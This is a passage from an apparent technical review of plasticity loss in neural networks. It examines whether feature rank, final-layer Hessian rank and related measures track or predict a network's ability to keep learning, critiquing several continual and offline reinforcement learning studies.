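The labels do not appear in the final-layer Hessian. The features depend on the inputs and the earlier weights, while *C*ₙ is constant under squared error and depends only on the predicted probabilities under cross-entropy. On Random Label MNIST, a task switch changes only the labels, so the final-layer Hessian is identical just before and just after the switch. On Permuted MNIST, the switch changes the inputs, which changes the final-layer Hessian.

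In the two-weight network used earlier, with output *ab* and *a* = *b* = 1, only *b* belongs to the output layer. The output layer's block of the Hessian is the single number *a*² = 1 whether the target is 1, −1 or 3, but the curved directions of the full Hessian differ across these targets.

### Squared error

With the loss ½‖*z* − *y*‖², every *C*ₙ is the identity matrix, and the formula becomes

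*H*_out = *I* ⊗ *M*, with *M* = ΦᵀΦ/*N*.

*M* is the second-moment matrix of the features. The block consists of *c* copies of *M* along its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are those of *M*, each repeated *c* times. They are the squared singular values of Φ divided by *N*. Each measure of the block's rank therefore has an equivalent among the feature ranks:

| Measure of the final-layer Hessian | Value under squared error |
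|---|---|
| Exact rank | *c* × exact rank of Φ |
| Entropy rank, participation ratio or stable rank | *c* × the same formula applied to the squared singular values of Φ |
| Threshold rank | *c* × energy rank of Φ, or up to *c* − 1 less |
| Epsilon-rank with cut-off ε | *c* × Lyle's count with cut-off √ε |

In the earlier layer with three units and four inputs, unit 3 is the sum of the other two, and *M* has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. With two outputs, the block's eigenvalues are 3, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The block's entropy rank is 3.51, twice the 1.75 computed from the squared singular values of Φ. The usual entropy rank of Φ, which uses the unsquared values, is 1.93.

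Under squared error, then, the final-layer Hessian provides no information about curvature beyond what the features already provide. If its rank and the feature rank both fall as a network loses plasticity, the two declines are a single observation.

The block also has the centring problem, because *M* uses raw activations. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) reports that the average input to each layer dominates the variation around it. That average produces one large eigenvalue, which can keep every relative measure of rank low.

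Leaving out the residual term keeps successful learning from being mistaken for plasticity loss. In the deep linear network used earlier to illustrate the rank formula, learning the task lowers the full Hessian's rank from 12,230 to 500, while the final-layer block's rank stays at 500 as long as the hidden layers pass on all 49 input directions. But when a new task brings the errors back, the block omits the other 11,730 curved directions.

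### Softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier usually turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function and trains on cross-entropy. If *p* is the list of probabilities for one example, then *C*ₙ = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ. For any list *v* of *c* numbers,

*v*ᵀ*C*ₙ*v* = Σₖ *p*ₖ*v*ₖ² − (Σₖ *p*ₖ*v*ₖ)²,

which is the variance of *v* when entry *k* has probability *p*ₖ. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so the variance is zero only when all the entries of *v* are equal. *C*ₙ therefore has rank *c* − 1. Its one flat direction raises all the outputs equally.

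The rank of the whole block follows from counting its flat directions. A change *V* in the output weights changes the outputs on example *n* by *Vh*ₙ, and the curvature along *V* is the average of the resulting variances. It is zero only if *V* raises all the outputs equally on every example. Let *r* be the rank of Φ. The features then leave *d* − *r* directions unused, and *V* can do anything there without affecting the outputs, which gives *c*(*d* − *r*) flat directions. In the *r* directions that the features do use, *V* must treat all the classes alike, which gives *r* more. The rank is what remains of the *cd* weights:

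*cd* − *c*(*d* − *r*) − *r* = (*c* − 1)*r*.

An effective rank can't exceed the exact rank, so none of the measures can exceed (*c* − 1)*r*. With ten classes and 200 features, the loss has nonzero curvature along at most 1,800 of the 2,000 directions. The Hessian's exact rank again gives no information beyond the exact rank of the features.

The effective rank also reflects how confident the predictions are, because each example's weight in the average depends on that confidence. The eigenvalues of *C*ₙ sum to 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ². The table gives this sum for ten classes when one class has the probability shown and the other nine share the rest equally.

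| Highest probability | Sum of eigenvalues | Relative to equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.722 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.189 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 2.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

A confident prediction has the same weight in the final layer's Hessian block whether or not it is correct, whereas a confident mistake has a large weight in the empirical Fisher.

Uneven confidence can lower the rank while the features stay the same. In a two-class problem with 100 examples whose feature vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, the block's entropy rank is 100 if every prediction is 50:50. If 90 of the predictions become 99.9% confident and ten stay at 50:50, the entropy rank falls to about 12.5. If all 100 become 99.9% confident, it stays at 100 because it depends only on the eigenvalues' relative sizes. But every eigenvalue shrinks to about 1/250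 of its former size, so an epsilon-rank could drop to zero.

Confidence can also raise the rank. Suppose two examples have feature vectors at right angles, one of length 10 and the other of length 1. The squared singular values are 100 and 1, which gives an entropy rank of 1.06. Longer feature vectors tend to produce larger outputs and therefore more confident predictions. If the network is about 99.75% confident on the first example and undecided on the second, the first example's weight is a hundredth of the second's. The two examples then contribute equally to the block, so its entropy rank is 2.

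A change in the softmax block's effective rank can thus come from the features, the predictions, or both. Computing the feature rank and recording the predicted probabilities on the same examples would show how much each contributes, without an extra pass through the network.

### Bekal's measurements

Bekal and colleagues measured the block while testing a design they call query-only attention, which keeps a store of recent examples. The network takes a new input and one stored example and outputs a single weight for that example's label. The prediction is the weighted sum of the stored labels. They compared this design with plain backpropagation, continual backpropagation, a full attention network and a version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a network to adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps.

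They computed the entropy rank of only the final layer's Hessian, at the start of each task, because they judged computing the full Hessian infeasible. They used three random seeds and tested on Slowly-Changing Regression and on Permuted MNIST with the images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The rank dropped steadily under plain backpropagation as performance declined, but hardly fell under the other methods. They describe the analysis as preliminary, but conclude that it supports the role of curvature in sustaining plasticity.

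That conclusion goes too far for Slowly-Changing Regression. The task has one output, and Bekal and colleagues score it by squared error. If they also trained on squared error, the final-layer Hessian is the second-moment matrix of the features, up to a constant, so the fall in its rank under plain backpropagation is a fall in feature rank. On Permuted MNIST, confidence may also have contributed to the fall, but Dohare and colleagues had already found that feature rank falls there under plain backpropagation.

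The set of methods also leaves out the most informative cases, L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb. In Dohare's experiments, both gave lower feature rank than plain backpropagation but preserved plasticity better. Measuring the final layer's Hessian block under both would show whether it tracks plasticity any better than feature rank does.

The methods that Bekal and colleagues did include are hard to compare because their final layers differ. The counts in the table include weights and biases, and those for Permuted MNIST assume a softmax output.

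| Benchmark | Model | Final layer | Parameters in it | Share of network | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Plain and continual backpropagation | 200 to 10 | 2,010 | 2.2% | 1,809 |
| Permuted MNIST | MAML | 100 to 10 | 1,010 | 3.9% | 909 |
| Permuted MNIST | Query-only attention | 100 to 1 | 101 | 0.1% | 101 |
| Slowly-Changing Regression | Plain and continual backpropagation, MAML | 40 to 1 | 41 | 4.7% | 41 |
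| Slowly-Changing Regression | Query-only attention | 20 to 1 | 21 | 2.5% | 21 |

The plain and query-only networks for Permuted MNIST both have about 92,000 parameters, but one block is 20 times as wide as the other. The blocks also differ in kind, because in query-only attention the final layer runs once for every stored example and the stored labels multiply its outputs. A label-weighted sum of activations over the stored examples therefore replaces *h*ₙ, and its rank depends on the stored examples as well as the network's features.

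Bekal and colleagues normalise the ranks to allow for size but do not state what they divide by, and the choice could reverse which network appears to lose more rank. Suppose the plain network's block starts with an entropy rank of 90 and the query-only block with 45, which are 4.5% and 45% of their parameter counts. If the plain rank then falls to 45 and the query-only rank to 40, dividing by the number of parameters shows a loss of 2.2 percentage points for the plain network and 5 for the query-only network. Dividing each rank by its own starting value shows losses of 50% and 11%.

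The fairest comparison is between plain and continual backpropagation, which used identical networks. But continual backpropagation failed to learn effectively on Slowly-Changing Regression, which Bekal and colleagues attribute to their purely online setting. They report almost no drop in rank for any method except plain backpropagation. If that includes this run, continual backpropagation learned poorly even though its rank stayed stable.

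The MAML result on Permuted MNIST is weak for a different reason. The MAML network trained on 75 tasks and the others on 7,500, so its rank had far less time to fall. The training procedures differed too. Plain backpropagation updated the weights after every image and stored no examples, whereas query-only attention used batches of 400 images and stored up to 1,000.

Bekal and colleagues do not report how the rank of the final layer's Hessian compares with that of the full Hessian. Their plain network for Permuted MNIST is the perceptron whose full Hessian would not fit on the 24 GB card they used. But their plain network for Slowly-Changing Regression has only 881 parameters, and its full Hessian takes up about 3 MB, so they could have computed it exactly at every task, as Lewandowski and colleagues did for a network about four times as large.

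They also left out their third benchmark, a sequence of two-class problems from Tiny ImageNet, because of computational constraints. On this benchmark, the plain network's final layer has 128 inputs and two outputs, for a total of 258 parameters. The formula above gives that layer's Hessian from one forward pass over a task's 1,000 training images, without computing any second derivatives of the network.

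### Whether one layer resembles the whole network

A final-layer measurement could still be useful if its rank rose and fell with that of the full Hessian. Cauchy's interlacing theorem guarantees that the *i*-th largest eigenvalue of a diagonal block is never greater than the *i*-th largest eigenvalue of the whole symmetric matrix. If 500 eigenvalues of the final-layer block exceed a cut-off, at least 500 eigenvalues of the full Hessian do too. But the full Hessian may have many more above the cut-off, so a low count in the block doesn't show that the network has lost its curved directions. For relative measures such as entropy rank, there is no guarantee either way, because a few very large eigenvalues in earlier layers can lower the full Hessian's rank without affecting the block.

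Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, compared the Hessian of each layer with that of the whole network, using VGG, ResNet and DenseNet convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The layers' spectra were largely similar to the whole network's. In almost every layer, the number of outlying eigenvalues equalled the number of classes.

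However, the middle layers' Hessian spectra matched the full network's most closely, by two different measures of the distance between spectra. Their largest eigenvalue also stayed closest to the full network's during training. When Sankar and colleagues penalised the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues in the middle layers alone, the test error was about the same as when they penalised every layer. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for example, it was 11.87% with the middle layers and 11.95% with every layer, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On this evidence, a middle layer is the best choice for a researcher who can compute the Hessian of only one layer.

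Two Hessians can have similar spectra but different ranks. Suppose 1% of the full Hessian's eigenvalues are 0.1 and the rest are zero, while 2% of one layer's eigenvalues are 0.1 and the rest are zero. Eigenvalues would have to move an average of only 0.001 to turn one distribution into the other, yet the layer has twice the proportion of curved directions. The spectra in this study also came from the Lanczos method with smoothing, which blurs the eigenvalues near zero.

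The most direct test of the output layer comes from Wang and Roberts (2023), in *The instabilities of large learning rate training*. They trained small networks on two artificial problems, fitting a W-shaped curve and separating the arms of a spiral. During training they computed the Hessian of the last layer, then of the last two layers, and so on up to the whole network. One of their measures was the number of effective parameters,

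*N*_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

Directions with eigenvalues far above α each add almost 1 to this sum, and those with eigenvalues far below α add almost nothing, so the sum is a smooth version of the epsilon-rank. With the output layer alone, the measure was flat, and they call it "highly uninformative". As they included more layers, it followed the full network's measure more closely, first in its relative changes and then in its absolute size. The output layer's leading eigenvectors were more useful, since moving the weights along them changed much the same parts of the fitted curve as moving along the full network's eigenvectors.

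A larger experiment by the same researchers gives more support for measuring only the output layer. In *SANE*, Wang and Roberts (2023) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in 32 configurations and correlated *N*_eff at the end of training with the loss on unseen images. The correlation was −0.88 for the output layer, which held 0.2% of the parameters, and −0.86 for the last three layers, which held 86.5%. But two measures can correlate equally well with a third quantity without agreeing with each other, and within a single run Wang and Roberts noticed a significant difference between the output layer's curves and those from the larger blocks. The experiment also involved no sequence of tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether the output layer reflects a gradual loss of curvature.

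*Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) also finds that the leading eigenvectors of single layers can approximate those of the whole network. But this result covers only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while most accounts of spectral collapse concern the many smaller eigenvalues.

Transformers are much less uniform than convolutional networks, so no single layer is likely to represent the whole network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, estimated a separate spectrum for each group of weights, such as the query, key and value matrices, and averaged the distance between every pair. At initialisation the average was about 0.1 for convolutional networks, 53 for the language model BERT, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for a vision transformer. For a pretrained GPT-2 it was 19, so training seems to reduce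 the differences without removing them. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) also found large differences in scale. In a one-block GPT-2, the Hessian entries were far smaller for the query weights than for the value weights.

The output layer of a language model is large because it has one output for every token in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, it has 50,257 outputs and 768 inputs, or 38.6 million weights. GPT-2 also uses these weights to represent its input tokens, so the outputs are not linear in the weights and the formula for the final-layer Hessian does not apply.

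### Interactions and earlier layers

Even if every layer had the same spectrum, the full Hessian would also contain the entries between layers, which Prakash and colleagues treat as approximately zero. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect small entries between the hidden units of one layer, but not between layers. In a two-class network with one hidden layer, the entries that link the incoming weights of two different hidden units contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident. They confirmed the pattern in a network with eight hidden units. But the same factor multiplies the Gauss-Newton part of each unit's own block. With ReLU units that part is the whole block, so confidence alone would shrink the entries within and between units equally.

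The links between the output layer and the layer below behave differently. Let *w* be the incoming weights of an active ReLU unit, *x* its input and *v* its outgoing weight. The entries that link *v* and *w* are

[ℓ″ *v*(*w*ᵀ*x*) + ℓ′] *x*,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the output. On a confident mistake, ℓ″ is close to zero but ℓ′ is close to its largest possible size. The final-layer block contains only ℓ″, so such an example almost disappears from it, while the interaction with the layer below is close to its strongest.

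Granziol and Juarev's measurements on language models also give little reason to ignore the interactions between layers. For convolutional networks, the question is open. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) repeats the finding that their layers have similar spectra, but notes that nobody in that line of work has checked whether the networks' Hessians are nearly block-diagonal.

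The formula depends on the earlier layers only through the features they produce on the sampled inputs. Two networks with the same features and predictions on those inputs have identical final-layer Hessians, even if only one of them can still change its earlier layers. The measure can therefore rank two networks by plasticity in the wrong order, as a constructed case in a later section shows.

A final-layer measurement may also miss a fall in Hessian rank during ordinary training. When the tanh network of Lewandowski and colleagues eventually lost plasticity, its estimated Hessian rank fell but its feature rank stayed constant. Under squared error, a final-layer measurement would not have shown that decline, except for any change that appears only when the singular values are squared. Under cross-entropy, it could have shown the decline only if the confidence of the network's predictions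 had also become more uneven.

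## Where rank and performance part ways

Most studies that link rank to learning varied only a few settings. When researchers vary more settings, the link weakens and sometimes reverses. This has happened with both feature rank and Hessian rank.

### Feature rank in a wider sweep

Kumar and colleagues found that Atari agents trained on recorded play scored worse as their feature rank fell. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested whether that link holds in other settings. They computed the same threshold rank of the last hidden layer on bsuite (a set of small diagnostic problems), Atari games, and DeepMind Lab (a more complex environment in which the agent needs memory). They also wanted a way to choose between candidate agents using a number computed from the network alone, because developers of offline agents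 often cannot test candidates in the real environment.

Their narrow sweep used one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. Agents with higher rank scored higher, as Kumar's results would suggest. The broad sweep added other models and many more settings. It included runs of 20 million gradient steps, some at 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 and others with 128 changes to the activation function, the amount of data, the loss and other settings. There the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank scored as well as the best agents in the narrow sweep, and some with high rank played badly.

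Replacing ReLU with tanh raised the final rank by about 67, and cutting the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 lowered it by about 54. No other change in that comparison moved it by more than about 15. Across 256 configurations on the games Asterix and Gravitar, rank correlated strongly with score in ReLU networks but not at all in tanh networks.

Gulcehre and colleagues could not set the rank directly, so they compared runs above and below a chosen rank. On Gravitar, ReLU networks above the median rank had a normalised score 1.15 higher than those below it. For tanh networks, the difference was 0.19. Whatever raised the rank in a run may also have raised its score, so these differences cannot be treated as causal effects.

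Dead units probably explain much of the difference between activation functions. If 400 of a layer's 512 units are dead, its rank cannot exceed 112. Tanh units don't die in this way. When Gulcehre and colleagues trained a recurrent network on DeepMind Lab, its rank held throughout training with tanh but collapsed with ReLU. Across their ReLU networks on Atari, final rank was strongly correlated with the number of dead units. In such networks, measuring rank may therefore add little to counting dead units.

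### Three phases of training

The relation also changes during a single run. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of an offline ReLU agent:

1. The rank collapses within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, and then slowly recovers. The agent learns simple behaviour that scores poorly, but the collapse doesn't make its performance any worse.
2. The rank rises and levels off, while the agent learns the more complex behaviour that earns high scores.
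3. The rank collapses again, often to 1, and the score often collapses with it. Many units are now dead.

The agent went through all three phases on Ms. Pac-Man but never left the first on Ice Hockey, where the recorded player was poor and most of the data amounted to random exploration. The third phase appeared only when the agent bootstrapped, that is, trained on its own estimates of future reward. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that this phase comes from errors in estimating the value of actions that the recordings don't contain.

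A low rank can thus mean that an agent has barely started learning or that it has broken down. Across the 12 learning rates, rank was highest at intermediate values, because agents with low rates were still in the first phase and those with high rates had already reached the third. With longer training, the peak moved towards lower rates as the slow learners entered the second phase and the fast ones the third. Counting dead units helps distinguish the two cases, because there are few in the first phase and many in the third.

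Rank can collapse even without bootstrapping. In behaviour cloning, where an agent learns to copy recorded actions through supervised learning, rank did not collapse at the default settings but did at high learning rates. In bootstrapped agents, it collapsed at lower learning rates and more severely.

### What holding the settings fixed would cost

A defender of feature rank can object that it is unfair to compare a tanh network with a ReLU network, or one learning rate with another. Gulcehre and colleagues partly agree. They find rank informative for ReLU networks trained by Q-learning with a fixed architecture, and recommend tracking it alongside the number of dead units. But they reject interpreting rank without controlling for the other factors, some of which may be unknown.

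This restriction removes one of the measure's main uses for practitioners, who need a number they can compare across learning rates or activation functions when choosing between them. Gulcehre and colleagues tested this use under favourable conditions, with ReLU networks that differed only in learning rate. For each Atari game, they picked the learning rate that gave either the highest rank or the fewest dead units, then computed the regret, which is how far that choice fell short of the best one.

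| Rule for choosing the learning rate | Regret after 2 million steps | Regret after 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest feature rank | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Lower regret is better. (One sentence in the paper reverses the scale, but that contradicts the usual definition and the paper's interpretation of the figures.) Rank was the better guide after short training, and dead units were better after long training, though standard errors of around 0.1 make the differences uncertain. To choose between the two measures, a practitioner would have to know in advance whether the short or long training case applied.

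With the settings held fixed, a developer also needs to know what rank is normal for them. Finding out requires reference runs with the same architecture and optimiser, continued until some of them fail, and avoiding such runs was one reason for wanting an indicator. In continual learning, such runs may be impossible. A developer can still track one network's rank over time, provided that nothing else changes during the run, which rules out a learning-rate schedule.

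Even within one run, rank and performance can move in opposite directions. Gulcehre and colleagues trained an agent normally for 50 million frames, then split it into two copies with the same architecture. They froze one copy and trained the other on the data the frozen copy generated by playing. Under Q-learning, the trained copy's rank stayed level while its score collapsed. Under two other losses, behaviour value estimation and training on the returns actually received, its rank rose while its score fell, though in most games the score fell less than under Q-learning.

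All of these results concern game scores rather than plasticity. An agent may play badly because its data are poor, even if it could still learn a new task quickly. The results are therefore direct evidence against rank as a measure of performance, but only indirect evidence against it as a measure of plasticity.

### A correlation that changes sign

Lyle and colleagues tested plasticity itself by turning image classification into simple reinforcement-learning problems. The agent sees an image from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and chooses one of ten actions. In the first version, it earns a reward if the action matches the image's class. In the second, random labels replace the true classes. In the third, each correct action leads to the next class, and the agent earns a reward only for the correct action on the last class.

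They trained 128 agents, varying the problem, the images, the optimiser and the random seed. Every 5,000 steps, they tested a copy of the network as described earlier, by training it for 2,000 steps on random targets. They used ten targets each time. To make a target, they took the output of a randomly initialised network, multiplied it by 100,000 and applied a sine, so that even similar images got unrelated values. They also shifted the targets to match the tested network's average prediction, because a fresh network's outputs start near zero, which would otherwise have given it an advantage.

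They reasoned that a real cause of plasticity loss should correlate with it in the same direction everywhere. Feature rank failed this test because its correlation with plasticity was positive under some reward rules and negative under others. The share of inactive features also failed. The correlations for weight norm and for the rank of the weight matrices changed sign between MNIST and CIFAR-10. All the correlations were weak, and many of the problems showed none.

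A third factor can reverse a correlation even when the effect is real, so Lyle and colleagues go too far in concluding that a quantity whose correlation reverses can be ruled out as a cause. Suppose plasticity equals *r* − *ku*, where *r* is feature rank and *u* is an unmeasured property of training. Suppose also that *r* = *u* + *e*, where *u* and *e* are independent and have equal variance. A straight line fitted to plasticity against rank then has slope 1 − *k*/2. If *k* is 0 in one environment and 3 in another, the slopes are 1 and −½, yet raising the rank by one while holding *u* fixed would add one to plasticity in both.

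The experiment therefore leaves open whether rank has some causal effect. It is stronger evidence against using rank as a diagnostic, because someone who measures a low rank without knowing the environment cannot tell whether it is a good or a bad sign.

### The tanh network

Feature rank can drop even when a network keeps its plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues found an example in the random-label experiment on 1,280 MNIST images described earlier, in which they varied only the activation function. Averaged over 30 runs, the tanh network's error stayed flat from task to task, but its feature rank dropped early on.

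The tanh network's feature rank dropped before the network lost plasticity, which might be read as an early warning, but the rank then stayed constant while plasticity declined.

Weight norm tracked plasticity loss no better in the same experiment. The ReLU network's weights stopped growing while its error kept rising, and the linear network's weights grew throughout even though it lost no plasticity.

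Lewandowski and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in larger experiments, where regularised networks kept their plasticity but their feature rank often fell. Rank rose only on Random Label CIFAR-10. Dohare's results on Permuted MNIST show the same mismatch, with plain backpropagation keeping more rank than L2 regularisation but losing more plasticity.

### When low rank does no harm

A network that has learned a task well may no longer need most of the directions it started with. Suppose that the target depends on two features plus random noise, and that the last hidden layer also carries 100 directions unrelated to it. With normally distributed features, fitting the output weights to *n* examples by least squares adds an average error on new inputs of

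σ²*p*/(*n* − *p* − 1),

where *p* is the number of directions and σ² is the variance of the noise. With 200 examples and all 102 directions, the added error is 1.05σ². If training the earlier layers removes the 100 useless directions, it is about 0.01σ². The rank has fallen from 102 to 2, and the network generalises far better.

To explain their high-scoring, low-rank agents, Gulcehre and colleagues propose that not all features are useful for the task and that dropping some may make the rest more robust. They cite earlier work on image classification by Minyoung Huh and others, which argued that low rank leads to better performance.

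Gulcehre and colleagues' own comparison of Q-learning with behaviour cloning is consistent with the idea. The Q-learning agents had much lower rank but scored higher, and they coped better with game images that were shifted or rescaled during play. But the two methods differ in much more than rank, so the comparison shows only that high rank is not necessary for good or robust play.

In the regression example, the low rank is harmless only while the target stays the same. If the next task depends on one of the 100 discarded directions, the output layer cannot fit that task until the earlier layers restore that direction. Compression can thus improve performance on the current task but slow learning on the next.

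Low rank can be harmless in the gradients too. Lyle and colleagues computed the cosine between the gradients of each pair of examples. The matrix of these cosines is closely related to the small matrix from which Lewandowski estimates Hessian rank. As they point out, a low rank means the gradients lie nearly along the same line, which can be good or bad. If two examples both have the gradient (1, 0), a step that helps one also helps the other. If their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any step that helps one harms the other, and the average gradient is zero. The matrix has rank 1 in both cases. The two cases differ only in the signs of the off-diagonal entries, which effective rank does not capture.

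### High Hessian rank at chance accuracy

Hessian rank passed the activation-function test that feature rank failed, and Lewandowski and colleagues proposed it as the consistent explanation. Baveja and colleagues, including Lewandowski, later found a case it doesn't explain. They trained a two-layer network with 256 units per layer on 40 random-label tasks. Each task consisted of 250 passes over the same 21,000 MNIST images. They compared L2 weight decay with the Wasserstein penalty, which sorts a layer's current weights and its initial weights by size and penalises the squared differences between values at the same position. Individual weights can therefore change a lot as long as the layer's overall distribution of weights stays similar.

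The Hessian rank remained high and fairly stable with both the Wasserstein penalty and L2 weight decay, so rank alone would not have revealed the difference in accuracy between the two networks. Accuracy stayed at about 0.65 with the Wasserstein penalty but fell to about 0.1 with L2 weight decay, which is chance level for ten classes.

The rank in this comparison is computed from an empirical Fisher estimate based on the gradients of 100 examples, and two features of this method could have kept the rank high in the failing network. First, the estimate weights each example by its error. A network that gives every class a probability of 10% makes an error of the same size on every example, so the weighting is as even as possible. Second, the effective rank Lewandowski applies to the estimate is relative, so it would not change even if weight decay shrank all the gradients a hundredfold. The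 case is therefore clearer evidence against the measure Baveja and colleagues used than against the idea that networks need curved directions.

The learning rate may also matter. Elsewhere in the same paper, Baveja and colleagues report that ordinary training often does make the spectrum collapse, particularly with L2 weight decay. Their default learning rate was 0.001, but the counterexample used 0.0001. If that explains the different results, Hessian rank, like feature rank, may be informative at one learning rate and misleading at another.

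Evidence from larger agents is limited. Lyle and colleagues plotted Hessian spectra for agents trained on 57 Atari games and saw no obvious relation between the spectra and performance. But they used only one random seed per game, and game scores do not measure plasticity directly.

### Noise and unstable sharpness

Baveja and colleagues argue that a network can have plenty of curved directions and still fail to learn because its steps are too large for the quality of its information. They describe two ways this can happen.

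The first is noise in the gradient. A batch of *B* examples gives the true gradient *g* plus an error whose average squared length is σ²/*B*, where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. If the curvature along the step is at most λ, a step of size η changes the loss on average by at most about

−η‖*g*‖² + ½η²λ(‖*g*‖² + σ²/*B*).

The first term is the progress made, and the second is the cost of overshooting, which the noise increases. This guarantees that the loss falls on average only if

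η < (2/λ) × ‖*g*‖²/(‖*g*‖² + σ²/*B*).

With a batch size *B* of 256, ‖*g*‖² = 1 and σ² = 2,560, σ²/*B* is 10 and the largest safe step is 1/11 of the noise-free limit, 2/λ. If ‖*g*‖² drops to 0.1 while the noise and the Hessian stay the same, the largest safe step shrinks ninefold, to about 1/101 of that limit.

The second problem is fluctuating sharpness. In plain gradient descent along one direction with a step size of 0.015, a constant curvature of 100 multiplies the error by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at each step, so the error shrinks. If the curvature alternates between 10 and 190, the average is still 100, but the multipliers are 0.85 and −1.85, so every pair of steps makes the error 57% larger. Baveja and colleagues measure this instability as the variance of the sharpness divided by its mean, after adjusting the sharpness for how Adam rescales its steps. Without that adjustment, the ratio in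 this example is 0 for the constant curvature and 81 for the alternating one.

Adam can also make the steps too large on its own. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. At the usual settings, the first average adapts much faster than the second. Lyle and colleagues describe how this mismatch enlarges the steps when a task switch suddenly makes the gradients large. If the old gradients were negligible and the new ones are constant, the step grows to about 6.6 times the learning rate within a dozen updates. In their experiment with random MNIST labels, this instability killed most of the ReLU units, and different optimiser settings prevented it. A low feature rank in such a network would be a symptom of bad optimiser settings.

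In the runs with L2 weight decay, Baveja and colleagues found that sharpness became more unstable before accuracy collapsed. They combined both signals into a single limit on each layer's step size. Every 40 steps, their scheduler lowers a layer's learning rate by 1% if its steps exceed the limit. Early in training, it can also raise the rate by 1% if the steps are well below the limit. The scheduler improved accuracy with L2 weight decay, with the Wasserstein penalty and with CReLU, an activation function that outputs the positive and negative parts of its input separately. It also did better than resetting at every task. Neither signal was as reliable alone. With the Wasserstein penalty, limiting the steps by sharpness alone eventually gave worse results than using no scheduler.

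The scheduler is good evidence that step size matters for plasticity, but weaker evidence that the two signals can replace rank. Its learning rates ended up resembling ordinary hand-made decay schedules, but the comparison doesn't include one of those, and it might have worked as well. Baveja and colleagues plotted how often the steps exceeded the combined limit to show that the limit predicts failures, but they first rescaled that curve to the range of the accuracy curve, so the match is only in shape. The main experiments used one small network, one type of task and three random seeds.

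They still give Hessian rank a role, arguing that losing curved directions matters when the gradient doesn't concentrate in those that remain. In their approximation, the largest safe step is proportional to the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the remaining directions. The limit falls by 10% if that share is 90%, however many directions have been lost, and by 90% if the share is 10%. This resembles Prakash's condition on where the error lies, and it explains how a network with low rank can keep learning.

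### Incremental CIFAR

On Incremental CIFAR, the mismatch between rank and performance is partly a measurement problem. Prakash and colleagues, who defend Hessian rank, found it less clearly related to performance across all 20 stages than across the first ten. They concede that epsilon-rank is "not an accurate measure" of spectral collapse there, because the later stages are harder and contain a smaller share of new material.

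The paper attributes the clearer relation in the first ten stages to their more similar difficulty, but the class counts don't support that explanation. Judged by number of classes, the later stages are more alike, because the number grows tenfold over the first ten stages, from 5 to 50, and less than doubles over the last ten, from 55 to 100.

The share of new classes fits better. At stage *k*, five of the network's 5*k* classes are new, so the new share is 1/*k*, or 50% at the second stage, 10% at the tenth and 5% at the last. A Hessian averaged over all the images therefore reflects the new classes less and less. Prakash and colleagues report the first ten stages separately after finding the full set unclear, so the clearer result is weaker evidence than if they had planned the split in advance.

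They still regard spectral collapse as a clear indicator on this benchmark, because plain and continual backpropagation lost plasticity and had sparse spectra, while L2 regularisation preserved plasticity and had a dense one. This compares training methods on the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between stages matter less. But it relies on a judgement about the shape of a few spectra, which the comparison across stages was meant to quantify.

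Dead-unit counts are just as hard to interpret here. They fell over the stages even though some of the networks were losing plasticity. Prakash and colleagues explain that with more classes, at least one image is more likely to activate a given unit, so they compared the counts with those of a network re-initialised at every stage. Hessian rank could similarly be computed on the five new classes alone, which would remove the dilution, and compared with a fresh network's rank on the same images, which would account for differences between the classes.

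## Whether the measures predict future learning

A measure can track how well a network has been learning without predicting how well it will learn the next task. Wang and colleagues tested whether the usual measures predict future learning, first on networks they built by hand and then on thousands of saved copies of trained networks. Feature rank and Hessian rank predicted it better than chance, but a measure based on the new task's gradient was more accurate than either.

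### The k-step gain

The quantity to predict is the *k*-step gain on a given task,

gain = (*L*₀ − *L*ₖ) / *L*₀,

where *L*₀ is the loss before any training on the task and *L*ₖ is the loss after *k* steps of mini-batch gradient descent, averaged over the random choice of batches. If ten steps reduce the loss from 2 to an average of 1.5, the ten-step gain is 0.25. A gain of 0 means no progress, and a negative gain means that training has made the loss worse.

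Lyle and colleagues' random-target test measures a network's general flexibility. The *k*-step gain is measured for a particular network and task, so a network can be plastic for one task and rigid for another.

Dividing by the starting loss favors networks that start with a high loss. A network whose loss falls from 4 to 2 has a gain of 0.5, and one whose loss falls from 1 to 0.8 has a gain of 0.2, even though the second ends with less than half the loss of the first. When *k* is small, the gain also measures how fast the loss falls in the first steps, rather than how low it eventually gets.

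### A stuck network with nearly full rank

Wang's first counterexample is a regression task with *n* inputs. Input *i* is a list of *n* numbers with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. The last two inputs are labeled 1 and −1, and the rest are labeled 0. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output.

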